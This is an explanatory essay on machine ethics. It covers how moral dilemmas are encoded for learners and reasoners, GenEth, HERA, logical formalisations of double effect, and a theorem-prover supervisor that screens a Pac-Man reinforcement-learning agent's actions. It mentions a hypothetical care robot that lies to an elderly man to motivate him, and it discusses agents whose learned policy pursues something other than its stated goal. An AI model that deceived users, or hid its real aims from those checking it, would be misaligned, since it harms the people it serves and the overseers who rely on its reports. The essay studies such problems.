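Machine ethics dilemmas arise only when the decision-maker is artificial. Terrorists have hijacked lorries and driven them into crowds. A lorry that took control from its driver whenever people were ahead could prevent such attacks, but robbers could then stop it by standing in front of it. The lorry therefore needs a way to decide when to overrule its driver.

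The students also built an online repository where researchers could search for dilemmas and add their own. Each record had nine fields, including the text of the dilemma, the possible actions, a logical version and the values of the duties involved, so one record could hold both formats. However, the database software did not enforce any structure, so a downloaded record might not contain a usable formula in its "logic" field.

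### The tunnel dilemma as numbers and as rules

The worked example comes from Jason Millar. Sarah is travelling in an autonomous car on a single-lane mountain road. Just before the car enters a narrow tunnel, a child runs into the road and trips. The car cannot brake in time, so it can either drive straight and kill the child or swerve into the wall beside the tunnel and kill Sarah.

For a learner, each action becomes a tuple, an ordered list of numbers showing which of eight features the action has. Most of the features adapt Ross's prima facie duties to machines, and five concern different kinds of harm.

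| Feature of the action | Drive straight | Swerve |
|---|---|---|
| f1: harms the owner or user | 0 | 1 |
| f2: harms another person | 1 | 0 |
| f3: harms an animal | 0 | 0 |
| f4: harms property | 0 | 1 |
| f5: allows external factors to cause harm | 0 | 0 |
| f6: violates the user's autonomy | 1 | 1 |
| f7: breaks faith or deceives | 0 | 0 |
| f8: violates privacy | 0 | 0 |

Driving straight is therefore (0,1,0,0,0,1,0,0) and swerving is (1,0,0,1,0,1,0,0). Both actions get a 1 for autonomy because the car takes the choice away from Sarah.

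For a reasoner, Bjørgen and colleagues use a notation based on Prolog, a logic programming language. A list of facts states that Sarah is a passenger, that the child is at the tunnel entrance, that the road is narrow, and that the car can drive straight, left or right. Rules then connect the actions to the features. In Prolog, the symbol `:-` means "if", and the conclusion goes on its left. The intended rules are:

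```
do(car, hit_wall) :-
    do(car, drive_left), type(road, mountain),
    type(road, narrow), quantity(road, lane, 1).
violates(hit_wall, f1) :-
    do(car, hit_wall), passenger(X, car).
violates(drive_straight, f2) :-
    do(car, drive_straight), at_location(child, entrance, tunnel).
```

Another rule like the first covers driving right. Every published rule is backwards, with the conditions on the left and the conclusion on the right. Read literally, the last rule means that the car drives straight if driving straight violates f2. Standard Prolog would reject the published rules because it allows only one conclusion per rule. The mistake is easy to correct, but it suggests that nobody ran the example.

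Even the corrected rules do not produce a result on their own, because they depend on what the car *does*, while the facts describe only what it *can* do. A reasoner has to suppose that the car takes one action, collect the violations, and repeat this for each action. It also has to treat the harm from hitting the wall as a consequence of swerving, although no rule specifies this link.

With those steps added, the rules give (0,1,0,0,0,0,0,0) for driving straight and (1,0,0,0,0,0,0,0) for swerving. Neither matches the published tuple, because the Prolog version has no rule for harm to property or for the loss of Sarah's autonomy.

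The missing rules can change the verdict. Suppose a designer adopts the crude principle that the car should choose the action with the fewest violations. In the tuples, driving straight has two violations and swerving has three, so the car kills the child because swerving would also damage property. In the Prolog rules, each action has one violation, so they tie. Leaving out autonomy makes no difference here because both actions violate it, but it would matter if the car could also hand control back to Sarah.

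### Translating between the formats

If the Prolog rules were complete, a program could compute the tuples from them by supposing each action in turn and checking all eight features. That check would have exposed the missing rules. But nobody could recover the child, the tunnel or the road from (0,1,0,0,0,1,0,0), because the same tuple would also describe a car that overruled its user and grazed a cyclist's knee. A single shared description should therefore store the facts and rules, and treat the tuples as a summary of them.

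The summary can also make different cases look the same. Diverting the trolley harms a person (f2), and leaving it alone allows harm (f5). The surgeon's choice has the same two features, because f6 covers only the autonomy of the machine's user and the healthy person is not a user. A learner that sees only these tuples has to treat the two dilemmas alike. A reasoner could distinguish them if someone added the fact that the surgeon needs the victim's body to save the others. Some reasoners need still more information. HERA's case format, for example, includes causes and intentions.

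The two formats share at most a description of the problem, since neither includes the answer. A learner also needs someone to label the preferable action in each training case, and a reasoner also needs a formal version of an ethical theory, which the tunnel example does not supply.

### How GenEth learns a principle

The tuples follow the input format of *GenEth*, a program that computer scientist Michael Anderson and philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson (2014) designed to help ethicists find general principles. It starts from particular cases in which ethicists agree about what to do.

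GenEth gives each action a whole-number score for each duty, positive if the action satisfies the duty and negative if it violates it. A case compares two actions. The program takes the scores of the action the ethicists prefer and subtracts the other action's scores. It then makes a swapped case by reversing the subtraction. A correct principle must accept the original case and reject the swapped one.

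A principle has one or more clauses, each of which sets a minimum for some of the differences. One action counts as preferable to another if the differences meet all the minimums in at least one clause. GenEth finds the clauses by inductive logic programming, a machine learning method that searches for logical rules to fit a set of examples. It starts with minimums so low that every case passes, and raises them until the swapped cases fail. If an original case also fails, it adds another clause to cover that case.

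In the Andersons' main example, a car must decide whether to take control from its driver. The duties, in order, are to prevent collisions, stay in lane and respect the driver's autonomy.

In Case 1, there is an object ahead and the driver moves into a clear lane. The ethicist judges that the car should not take control. Leaving the driver in control scores (1,−1,1) and taking control scores (1,−1,−1), so the difference is (0,0,2). Swapping the two actions gives (0,0,−2). GenEth starts with a minimum of −2 for each duty, which accepts both cases. Raising the minimum for autonomy to −1 is enough to reject the swapped case.

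In Case 2, the driver keeps drifting out of the lane although there is nothing ahead, and the verdict is that the car should take control. The difference is (1,1,−1) minus (1,−1,1), or (0,2,−2). This fails the principle from Case 1 because the autonomy value, −2, is below −1. GenEth therefore learns a new principle with two clauses. Clause A requires at least −1 for both staying in lane and autonomy, and clause B requires at least 1 for staying in lane.

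| Case | Difference | Clause A | Clause B | Principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | (0,0,2) | passes | fails | accepts |
| Case 1, swapped | (0,0,−2) | fails | fails | rejects |
| Case 2 | (0,2,−2) | fails | passes | accepts |
| Case 2, swapped | (0,−2,2) | fails | fails | rejects |

Later cases add new duties. One, in which a driver is speeding to get a passenger to hospital, adds duties to keep to the speed limit and to prevent imminent harm to people. After six cases, the principle has five clauses.

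An action satisfies one of those clauses if it does better at staying in lane, and another if it does better at preventing harm to people. Suppose a driver leaves the lane to avoid a pedestrian. If the car takes control and stays in lane, it satisfies the first clause, and if it lets the driver swerve, it satisfies the second. The principle therefore ranks hitting the pedestrian and leaving the lane equally. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that six cases cannot cover everything and expect more cases to refine the principle. An ethicist would have to notice this problem before they could fix it by adding the pedestrian as a seventh case.

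GenEth can detect some gaps on its own. If two cases have the same scores but opposite verdicts, the program reports a contradiction, and the ethicist has to add a missing feature or a finer scale. Given the trolley and surgeon cases, the ethicist would have to add something beyond the eight features of the tunnel example. This advantage is lost if the list of features is fixed.

The program handles genuine dilemmas less well. If an agent can save only one of two drowning children, both rescues have the same scores, so every difference is zero. Swapping the two actions also gives all zeros, so no principle can accept one ordering and reject the other. As with equal rewards in reinforcement learning, the tie does not show that the choice is a dilemma. The separate scores show that each rescue leaves a child to drown, but subtracting them removes this information.

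### Testing the learned principles

Anderson and Anderson tested the principles with what they call an Ethical Turing Test, which compares a machine's answers with those of ethicists. Five ethicists answered 28 multiple-choice questions about medication reminders, patients who refuse treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Of their 140 answers, 123 matched GenEth's, or about 88 per cent, and the majority answer matched GenEth's on every question.

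This result is less impressive than it sounds, because about 60 per cent of the questions came from the training cases, which the learned principles fit by design. One of the five was the project's ethicist, who agreed with GenEth every time. Without that person, agreement falls to 95 of 112, about 85 per cent. The most disputed questions were about whether a health worker should try again to change the mind of a patient who has refused treatment.

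We also learn little about hard dilemmas from the test. The Andersons think that machines should not make decisions where ethicists disagree, and they looked for cases with a consensus. Hooker and Kim, in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, reply that a machine may have to choose anyway, since not choosing is a choice. The car at the tunnel, for example, will hit the child unless it swerves.

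Hooker and Kim also object to how the Andersons represent autonomy. They imagine a company that sends an innocent manager to prison to raise its share price, which benefits 10,000 people. To rule this out, they argue, the violation of her autonomy would need a score of −10,001, yet −2 would be enough if only one person benefited. This is a good objection to a principle that adds the scores, but GenEth can set a separate minimum for autonomy that no amount of benefit can override. The Andersons chose inductive logic programming partly because they had shown that simple weights cannot capture how duties interact.

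### Whether dilemmas can be benchmarks

A benchmark needs a set of problems and a way to score the answers. For image recognition, the score might be the share of pictures that a program labels correctly. LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, argues that using dilemmas as benchmarks is a category mistake because they are designed to have no right answer. Philosophers vary the details of a dilemma until people's intuitions change, and then try to explain the change. They conclude only that if people have certain intuitions, a particular consideration explains them.

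Researchers often use opinion surveys in place of right answers. LaCroix's main example is the Moral Machine Experiment, an online game that asked people whom an autonomous car should spare in a crash and collected nearly 40 million responses. A car that scored well against these data would agree with the average respondent, but that agreement would not show that its choices are ethical.

In 2025, LaCroix and Luccioni extended the argument to all ethics benchmarks. They point out that such a benchmark presupposes moral facts that we can know, and philosophers dispute whether there are any. They add that even if such facts exist, no test set can cover all the rare situations in which a mistake would be most serious. They would prefer researchers to talk about values and say whose values they mean.

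Both papers cite Bjørgen and colleagues as an example of the mistake. The criticism applies to the tunnel dilemma, which has no agreed answer, but not to much of the rest of the proposal. Bjørgen and colleagues themselves considered philosophers' dilemmas less suitable as benchmarks than the other two classes. Cake or death has an answer that almost everyone accepts, so a machine that kills its user has failed. This test may only measure agreement with people, but the user needs the machine to agree on this point.

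The lorry dilemma has no agreed answer either, but Bjørgen and colleagues also wanted to use such cases to find out which theory or values a machine follows. This use does not require a right answer, and it resembles the conditional reasoning that LaCroix considers legitimate. Identifying the theory or values would take many cases, since different theories often recommend the same action.

Dilemmas can also test whether a program applies a given theory correctly. LaCroix allows that dilemmas could validate a machine if we knew which theory was right. For this test, though, an engineer can assume a theory, work out what it requires in the tunnel dilemma, and check that the reasoner reaches the same conclusion. This would catch a reversed rule even if the theory is false.

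### What became of the repository

The repository does not appear to have lasted as a community project, though someone could be using a private copy. Its code, which Foxboron (2017) published on GitHub as *DilemmaZ*, last changed in May 2018. By February 2025, other users had made three copies of it, and none had given it a star. The data catalogue entry by Bjorgen, Madsen and colleagues (2017), also called *DilemmaZ*, lists only a "Read me" file and has not changed since January 2018.

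Dennis, Slavkovik and Quan, two of whom were among the original authors, describe the 2018 collection in *Benchmarking Machine Ethics* (2026) as small and written in unstructured natural language. They say that nobody tried to put the examples in a form that a computer could use directly. The tunnel dilemma shows what such a form might look like, but the collection did not adopt that form.

Dennis and colleagues also discuss newer machine ethics benchmarks, including text-based adventure games with moral annotations and problems about distributing energy. As far as they know, nobody outside the team that made each set uses it. Language model researchers have produced more datasets, including DailyDilemmas, which has 1,360 everyday dilemmas and lists the people affected and the values at stake for each of two actions. These lists are similar to the feature tuples, but the dataset has no rules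 for a logical reasoner. The field had not adopted a shared format by 2026, and Dennis and colleagues still list this among their open challenges. They want descriptions that others can convert into frameworks based on duties, virtues, outcomes or intentions, which requires much more information than eight features can provide.

### The three tests

Different learners can use the same tuples, as long as they accept a table of features. Anderson and Anderson tried a decision tree, another common learning method, on their driving cases and found that its rule covered fewer new cases than GenEth's. So two learners can reach different verdicts from the same description. A reinforcement learner would also need information about how each action changes the situation. Bjørgen and colleagues anticipated a further difficulty with deep learning, because a neural network finds its own features, and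 these may not be the ethically relevant ones.

Whether someone can change the norms without retraining depends on the format. With the Prolog version, a designer can replace the ethical theory and leave the facts about the tunnel alone. In GenEth, the norms are in the learned principle, so if the ethicists give a new verdict, someone has to run the learner again. With six cases, this takes little work, and the car does not have to relearn how to steer. But Anderson and Anderson want the principle to choose all of a machine's ethically relevant actions, including whether it stays on or enters sleep mode to save energy, so a revised principle could affect almost everything the machine does.

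A Prolog reasoner with a fixed theory passes the third test because it uses no rewards or learned policy. GenEth passes too, although its verdicts depend on the ethicists' cases and on how the algorithm generalises from them. In a working car, both systems need scores for an action before they can judge it, and Anderson and Anderson leave the scoring to other parts of the machine. If a learned vision system mistakes the child for a shadow, driving straight gets a 0 for harming another person, and the car drives on even if its principle is perfect.

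## Judging a dilemma by double effect and other principles

The trolley case and the surgeon's case have the same numbers for the eight features of the tunnel dilemma, although most people judge the two cases differently. The doctrine of double effect, a well-known attempt to explain this difference, sets out when an agent may do something that has both good and bad effects.

Philosophers often illustrate the doctrine of double effect with two versions of the trolley problem. In the switch case, diverting the trolley kills one person instead of five. In the footbridge case, the agent has no switch but is standing on a bridge next to a large man and could stop the trolley by pushing him in front of it. In both cases, acting kills one person and saves five. The doctrine permits throwing the switch but forbids pushing the man.

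An action satisfies the doctrine if it meets five conditions:

1. The act itself is good or neutral, apart from its effects.
2. The agent does not intend the harm.
3. The agent intends a good effect.
4. The harm is not a means to the good effect.
5. The good effect is important enough to justify the harm.

Pushing the man fails condition 4, because the trolley stops only if it hits him. Throwing the switch passes, because the five would be just as safe if the other track were empty. A list of outcomes doesn't show this difference, because both cases have one death and five survivors. Checking condition 4 requires a record of which events cause which, and checking conditions 2 and 3 requires a record of what the agent is trying to achieve.

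One reason to program the doctrine into machines is that people seem to follow it. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) cites experiments by Hauser and colleagues in which many participants made choices that fitted the doctrine, whatever their ethical views. But it also cites Malle and colleagues, who found that people judge such situations differently when a robot is involved.

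### HERA's causal models

Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel (2017), in *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, present a software library that judges a situation by several principles. The designer first describes the situation in a causal agency model, which has six parts:

- the actions;
- the consequences, each of which is true or false;
- an equation for each consequence, which gives the conditions under which it is true;
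- a whole-number utility for each action and consequence;
- the things the agent intends by each action;
- the options, each of which involves exactly one action.

There is no separate list of background conditions. The equations simply take for granted that the trolley is already heading for the five. Here is the switch case, with a1 for throwing the switch and a2 for refraining:

```
c1 := a1         (the one person dies)
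c2 := ¬a1        (the five die)
u(c1) = −1, u(¬c1) = 1, u(c2) = −5, u(¬c2) = 5
I(a1) = {a1, ¬c2}
```

The last line means that the agent intends to throw the switch and to keep the five alive.

The utilitarian principle permits the option with the highest total utility. Throwing the switch scores −1 + 5 = 4 and refraining scores 1 − 5 = −4, so the agent must throw it. The Pareto principle permits any option that no other option dominates. One option dominates another if it has all the other's good consequences, has no bad consequence that the other lacks, and is better in at least one respect. The one person dies if the agent throws the switch and the five die if it refrains, so neither option dominates the other and the agent may do either.

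For double effect, the program tests whether the harm is a but-for cause of the good effect, meaning that both occur and the good effect would not have occurred without the harm. It sets the harm to false, leaves the other equations unchanged and recalculates. If the agent throws the switch but c1, the one death, is set to false, the five still survive because c2 depends only on a1. The one death is therefore not a means of saving them, and throwing the switch is permissible. This verdict depends on counting prevented deaths as consequences. The paper's definition of a direct consequence covers only variables that become true, so under a literal reading, throwing the switch would fail conditions 3 and 5.

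Lindner and colleagues do not model the footbridge case, but changing one equation is enough to do so. Here a1 is pushing the man, c1 is his death, and the second line becomes `c2 := ¬c1`, so that the five die unless he does. If c1 is forced to be false, the five die, so his death is a but-for cause of their survival and pushing fails condition 4. The utilities and the other two verdicts stay the same.

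| Principle | Throw the switch | Refrain | Push the man | Refrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | permitted | forbidden | permitted | forbidden |
| Pareto | permitted | permitted | permitted | permitted |
| Double effect | permitted | not applicable | forbidden | not applicable |

Refraining causes nothing in these models, so the paper's table lists double effect as not applicable to refraining, although the text describes refraining as permissible.

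The footbridge verdict also depends on how finely the designer divides up events. Suppose the designer adds a variable b for "the man's body blocks the track":

```
b  := a1
c1 := b          (the man dies)
c2 := ¬b         (the five die)
```

If the program now forces c1 to be false, the body still blocks the track and the five survive. The man's death is no longer a means to saving them, so double effect permits pushing him. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness. A person can reply that being hit by a trolley is too close to being killed by it for the distinction to matter, but the model has no measure of closeness.

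One of the published examples has the same structure. A boat will sink unless the crew throws the heaviest person overboard, which would save the other three. Double effect permits this, and Lindner and colleagues explain that throwing him overboard is not a but-for cause of his death because he would drown anyway. But their model also makes the rescue depend on the boat staying afloat rather than on his death, so his death would not count as a means even if he could otherwise have survived.

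Using several principles lets a robot hesitate or ask a person when the principles disagree. Lindner and colleagues cite a psychological study in which the utilitarian and Pareto principles disagreed in exactly the cases that people found difficult. However, the robot would have no such reason to hesitate over the two children in the lake, because both principles permit rescuing either child and forbid doing nothing. This shared verdict amounts to Donagan's disjunctive obligation.

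HERA can also explain its verdicts. In another example, a care robot gets the elderly Mr Smith to exercise by telling him, falsely, that it will go to the junkyard if it fails to motivate him. His false belief has utility −1 and his health 5. Double effect forbids the lie because the false belief is a means to his health. The team's prototype robot, IMMANUEL, can give this as its reason.

### A proof before the robot acts

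Another line of research began with Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006), in *Toward a general logicist methodology for engineering ethically correct robots*. Using hospital robots as their example, they proposed that a robot should perform only those actions that it can prove permissible in a deontic logic that people have selected. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord later formalised double effect in a richer logic, the deontic cognitive event calculus. Its main operators are:

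- **K(a, t, φ)** and **B(a, t, φ)**: at time t, agent a knows or believes φ.
- **I(a, t, φ)**: at time t, agent a intends φ.
- **O(a, t, σ, φ)**: at time t, agent a ought to bring about φ, given situation σ.

The underlying event calculus describes how actions bring about or end states of the world, such as "the trolley is on track 1". This calculus gives its operators meaning through rules of inference instead of the possible worlds used in standard deontic logic.

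Knowledge and intention need special operators because ordinary substitution fails for them. Suppose a detective knows that the owner of the knife is the killer but does not know that Moe is the killer. Moe is the owner of the knife. If knowledge were an ordinary predicate, a reasoner could replace "the owner of the knife" with "Moe" and conclude that the detective knows Moe is the killer, which contradicts the supposition.

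If the agent knows it is in situation σ, has an obligation in σ and believes it has this obligation, the calculus derives that the agent intends to fulfil it. In the trolley model, which has two people on the main track rather than five, the designer writes down an obligation to save them, and the reasoner derives the intention to do so.

The model contains no duty towards the third person, so the conflict is between an obligation and a bad effect. This counts as a moral dilemma because Govindarajulu and Bringsjord use the term for any situation in which actions with both good and bad effects seem unavoidable. If a designer gave the agent at the lake a duty to each child, the rule would produce an intention to save each of them without checking whether the agent could save both.

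Let Γ be everything the agent has as background knowledge. An action α at time t complies with double effect if:

- **F1:** Γ does not prove that α is forbidden.
- **F2:** Γ proves that the net utility of α is greater than a positive threshold γ. For each moment after t up to a horizon H, the reasoner adds the utilities of the states that α starts and subtracts those of the states that α ends.
- **F3:** Γ proves that the agent intends at least one good effect, which must be enough to satisfy F2 without the other good effects, and does not prove that the agent intends any bad effect.
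- **F4:** Γ proves that no bad effect is a means to a good one.

They also describe a condition that the agent would rather not be in the situation at all, but they leave it out because it is hard to automate. Two of the printed formulas contain slips. F1 has an extra negation, and the test for means keeps the formulas it should delete. The prose makes the intended versions clear.

In the trolley model, each death has utility −1 and the threshold γ is 0.5. Diverting the trolley starts one death and prevents two. If the prevented deaths count as states that the action ends, the net utility is −1 − (−2) = 1 at each moment, which is above the threshold.

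The reasoner tests whether a harm is a means by deleting every formula that mentions anyone or anything involved in the harm and checking whether the good effect disappears. Without the man on the footbridge, nothing stops the trolley and the two people die, so his death is a means. The death of the person on the side track is not, because the trolley would still change tracks and the two people would live if that person were absent. Adding a separate variable for the man's body would not change the result, because the test removes him altogether. This test therefore handles the footbridge case more reliably than HERA's.

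But the definition seems to go wrong when the same person receives both the benefit and the harm, which would happen constantly for a hospital robot. Suppose a drug makes a patient feel sick and later cures her. If the reasoner deletes every formula about the patient, it also deletes the cure, so her nausea counts as a means and the doctrine forbids the drug. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledge that the definition becomes unintuitive when two events share an object.

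Their program reached the expected verdicts, and the two cases differed only on F4:

| | Switch | Footbridge |
|---|---|---|
| Formulas in the model | 39 | 38 |
| Simulation without the action | 0.591 s | 0.602 s |
| Simulation with the action | 1.116 s | 0.801 s |
| Checking F4 | 0.49 s (holds) | 0.055 s (fails) |

Checking F1 and F3 took another 0.57 seconds for both cases together. The switch case therefore took more than two seconds, which is probably too slow for the car at the tunnel.

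Faster computers would help with this, but not with F1 and half of F3, which require that no proof exists. Even in ordinary first-order logic, no program can always establish that a proof doesn't exist. If the reasoner runs out of time before it proves that an action is forbidden, the action looks acceptable. The 2006 proposal had the safer default, because the robot would not act without a proof that the action was permissible.

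Researchers have since used the calculus for other ethical theories. Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021), in *Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments*, applied double effect to a case with conflicting reports. A military squad wants to destroy an old hospital building that terrorists may be using. One drone detects nobody inside, radar detects two people who seem to be assembling a weapon, and a second, repaired drone identifies them as civilians with a car engine. The program concludes that the benefit condition fails and does not approve the attack. This seems the right decision, but the program counts the two drones' reports as a majority against the radar's, even though one drone detected nobody and the other detected two civilians.

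### Frameworks that may give no verdict

*How ethical frameworks answer to ethical dilemmas* (Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier, 2016) describes a situation using facts that each take one of two opposite values, such as "five people alive" and "five people dead". A decision leads to an event, which may change the facts. Under each ethical framework, the decision is then acceptable, unacceptable or undetermined.

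Their consequentialist framework compares the good facts that result from two decisions, and then the bad facts. One decision is better only if it is preferable on both. The deontological framework considers only how the designer has classified the decision, as good, neutral, bad or undetermined. Their version of double effect has three rules: the decision must not be bad in itself, no bad fact may lead to a good one, and the bad facts must be proportional to the good ones. They leave out intended harm because they assume nobody has designed the agent to do evil.

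| Decision | Consequentialist | Deontological | Double effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throw the switch | acceptable | acceptable | acceptable |
| Do nothing at the switch | unacceptable | acceptable | unacceptable |
| Push the man | acceptable | unacceptable | unacceptable |
| Do nothing on the footbridge | unacceptable | acceptable | unacceptable |

Double effect permits neither option on the footbridge. Doing nothing fails because five deaths are out of proportion to the one life saved. The footbridge is therefore an "ultimate" dilemma in Demaree-Cotton and Kahane's sense. This result is odd because people usually cite double effect to explain why the agent may refuse to push.

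Neither trolley case produces the verdict "undetermined", but the definitions allow it in other cases. The consequentialist verdict is undetermined if one decision does both more good and more harm than the other, or if the designer has not ranked the facts. The two children in the lake and Sartre's student would both be undetermined, the children because neither life is preferable and the student because his duties may not be comparable. The verdict identifies both as hard cases but does not distinguish equal claims from incomparable ones. The deontological verdict is undetermined if the designer cannot classify the decision, as in Bonnemains and colleagues' example of someone who hears one person lie to another and does not react.

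They propose two tests of proportionality. The "democratic" test requires every bad fact to be proportional to some good fact. The "elitist" test requires every good fact to have some bad fact proportional to it. In their example, Sam could get a candy by killing the seller, but he would go to jail and never have candy again. None of these harms is proportional to a candy, so the killing fails both tests. But guilt is proportional to a candy, so if Sam would also feel guilty, the killing passes the elitist test. Adding a harm therefore makes the action look better, a problem the democratic test does not have.

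Bonnemains and colleagues conclude that one framework is not enough and that an agent should consult as many as possible. They suggest looking into voting systems and game theory to decide what the agent should do when the frameworks disagree.

### What a model of the switch must contain

All three systems can represent the switch, but the designer has to supply different information for each.

| | HERA | Govindarajulu and Bringsjord | Bonnemains and colleagues |
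|---|---|---|---|
| What happens | an equation for each death | formulas about tracks, positions and time | an event and resulting facts for each decision |
| Value of the effects | a number for each death and survival | −1 for each death | rankings of facts and judgements of proportion |
| Status of the act itself | a utility | any prohibition on it | a classification such as "neutral" |
| The agent's aim | a list for each action | an obligation, from which the aim follows | nothing |
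| Whether the harm is a means | calculated by changing a variable | calculated by removing the victim | stated by the designer |

The last row matters most because it separates the switch case from the footbridge case. Bonnemains and colleagues simply state that the man's death leads to the survival of the five. HERA calculates the answer, but a designer can change it by adding a variable. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's model gives the designer less control over the answer but requires much more detail about the world.

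### Whether a trained agent has intentions

A HERA designer writes down what the agent intends. This makes sense for an agent that follows a plan with a stated goal, but a trained agent may have only a policy. The lake agent wades in because that action has the higher expected reward. Its table of estimates does not show whether it is trying to save the child or to earn 5 points, or whether those aims differ for the agent.

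Govindarajulu and Bringsjord agree that describing the agent's utilities is not enough. They imagine two self-driving systems with the same utilities and the same available actions, one of which has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so whenever it can. Each system has to hit either a person or a dog, and each hits the dog. Double effect forbids this action for the system that intends to kill dogs but permits the same action for the other.

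In response to a possible objection that an agent's intentions follow from its utilities, they argue that intention depends at least on both utility and the perceived chance of success. Most people would value winning a million dollars, for example, but do not intend to win it because they know how unlikely it is. How utility and the perceived chance of success produce an intention is an open question.

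This reply is less convincing for a learning agent, which may be able to estimate both. It is harder to distinguish the effects the agent acts to bring about from those it only expects. An agent that throws the switch can predict one death and five survivals with equal confidence, and if it maximises total reward, it adds both outcomes into the same sum.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's practical answer is to require a "gray box", a system whose intentions and prohibitions are accessible to anyone checking it. A planner with an explicit goal can meet this requirement, but a black box that only turns perceptions into actions cannot, and a checker who asked it for its intentions would have to trust its answer. For systems based on a Markov decision process, they suggest dividing each state into separate variables, so that good and bad effects can be told apart, and adding goal states for the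 agent to seek while it maximises reward.

Goal states show what the designer wants, which may not be what the policy pursues. If the goal is "the child is safe" but the trained agent leaves the child in the water and walks on to lunch, the model still represents the agent as intending to rescue the child.

Observing the agent in other situations might work better. On an empty road with a dog at the edge, the system with a preference for killing dogs would swerve towards it and the other would not. But an engineer would need to think of the right situations, and a policy that behaves well on an empty road may behave differently in an emergency.

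An engineer could also drop the conditions about intention. In all three systems, the switch and footbridge cases differ in whether the harm is a means, while the agent's aim is either the same in both cases or absent from the model. But without those conditions, the doctrine would no longer give grounds for objecting to the driver that enjoys hitting dogs.

### The three tests

Different learners could use the same causal description, because the trolley's path does not depend on how the agent learned to operate the switch. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord make the broader claim that a double-effect layer could check any architecture that exposes the required information, including a deep neural network. That information includes a trained agent's intentions, which someone would have to identify separately for each learner. As in the tunnel dilemma, the verdict also depends on how the robot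 turns its perceptions into facts, which it may do with a learned classifier. *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind* raises this problem even for a perfect ethical reasoner.

A HERA designer can change the norms, and so the verdict, by replacing one principle with another, without changing the causal model or retraining the agent. In the deontic cognitive event calculus, editing an obligation also changes the intention that the reasoner derives from it. This suits an agent that acts on the reasoner's conclusions. But if a trained policy controls the agent, the formal model will contain an intention that the policy may not have, at least until someone retrains the policy.

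The utilitarian and Pareto principles pass the third test, because they use the utilities in the model and not the agent's rewards or policy. But if a robot learns what people value, its verdicts can still depend on whom it has observed, even though the principle stays the same. Lindner and colleagues describe a version of HERA that learns this way, using "cake or death" as the example. The robot starts out not knowing whether cakes or deaths are good. After it observes someone praising a cake and someone condemning a death, its confidence that the utilitarian principle permits baking rises from 50 to 80 per cent.

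If a trained agent's intentions depend on its policy, double effect in its full form fails the third test. The two self-driving systems get different verdicts for the same action because they have learned different things. Defenders of the doctrine would not want an engineer to remove this dependence, since they believe an agent's reasons affect whether its action is permissible. The version by Bonnemains and colleagues passes the test only because it ignores those reasons.

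## A theorem prover that supervises a trained agent

Editing an obligation in a formal model does not change the behavior of an agent whose actions are controlled by a trained policy. One remedy is to place the reasoner between the policy and the action. Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues did this in *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021), with a program that checks each move of a trained agent against a list of norms. They wrote the norms in defeasible deontic logic and used a theorem prover called SPINdle to derive every conclusion the rules support. They chose this logic partly for speed, since deriving the conclusions takes time proportional to the size of the rule set.

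The test agent plays the arcade game Pac-Man, moving through a maze and eating food pellets while two ghosts, one blue and one orange, wander at random. A ghost that catches Pac-Man ends the game, but eating a power pellet makes the ghosts "scared", and Pac-Man can then eat them. Pac-Man gains 10 points for each food pellet, 200 for each scared ghost and 500 for a win, and loses 1 point for each move. The "vegan" norm forbids eating ghosts, which conflicts with the goal of a high score. The maximum score is 2,170 points, or 1,370 without eating ghosts.

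The agent uses Q-learning, a common form of reinforcement learning. It estimates the total future reward of each action in each state and takes the action with the highest estimate. The maze has too many states to store these estimates in a table, so the agent calculates them from weighted features, such as the distance to a ghost. Training adjusts the weights.

### One decision

Suppose Pac-Man is at column 2, row 3, and a scared ghost is two cells to the north. Pac-Man can go north, south or east, or stop. A translator first turns the state into facts, which serve as its labels: the two positions and the statement that the ghost is scared. It then adds the norms as rules, where → marks a rule without exceptions and ⇒ a defeasible one:

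```
pacman(2,3), ghost(2,5)  →  north_range
⇒ O ¬eat
scared, north_range, O ¬eat  ⇒  O ¬north
```

The middle rule is the vegan norm. The agent has no action called "eat", so the designer needs the other two rules to connect the norm to actions the agent can take. Going north counts as eating here because the ghost might step into the same cell. Neufeld and colleagues deliberately treat any move that could reasonably lead to a violation as a violation.

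SPINdle derives O¬eat from these rules, and then O¬north. The supervisor deletes north from the list of actions and passes on the other three. If the agent's estimates are 400 for north, 390 for east, 350 for south and 340 for stopping, it goes east, whereas it would have gone north without the supervisor. In later tests, the prover took 1.1 milliseconds on average, and at most 97 milliseconds, to reach its conclusions.

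### When every action breaks a norm

Two scared ghosts can trap Pac-Man in a corridor. Going either way counts as eating a ghost, and so does standing still, because a ghost may walk into Pac-Man. The supervisor then looks for the "lesser evil". It takes each action in turn, adds an obligation to perform it to the facts, and reads the prover's log to see how the norms fare:

score = rules applied − rules defeated

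An obligation to go east, for example, defeats every rule that forbids going east. The supervisor passes the highest-scoring action, or actions if several tie, to the learned policy, which chooses among them. Neufeld and colleagues took the idea from Kumārila, a seventh-century Indian philosopher who wrote about conflicts between commands in the Vedas. He discussed the principle that one should prefer the norm that conflicts with the fewest others.

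This method counts rules without weighting them by importance, so a designer who writes one prohibition as two rules doubles its influence on the score. Van Fraassen's results similarly depend on whether two commands are joined with "and".

### The Pac-Man games

The first paper reports six tests of 100 games each. In *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022) trained the agent for 250 games, tested it in 1,000, and compared two learned policies. The "hungry" policy pursues scared ghosts for points. The "safe" policy avoids all ghosts because its training did not distinguish scared ghosts from dangerous ones.

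| Norms | Policy | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | safe | 90.5% | 1,208 | 0.067 |
| none | hungry | 90.9% | 1,608 | 1.74 |
| vegan | safe | 91.4% | 1,217 | 0.020 |
| vegan | hungry | 90.7% | 1,210 | 0.043 |
| vegetarian | hungry | 89.3% | 1,344 | 0.79 |
| cautious | hungry | 13.9% | 28 | 0 |
| over-cautious | hungry | 0% | −175 | 0 |

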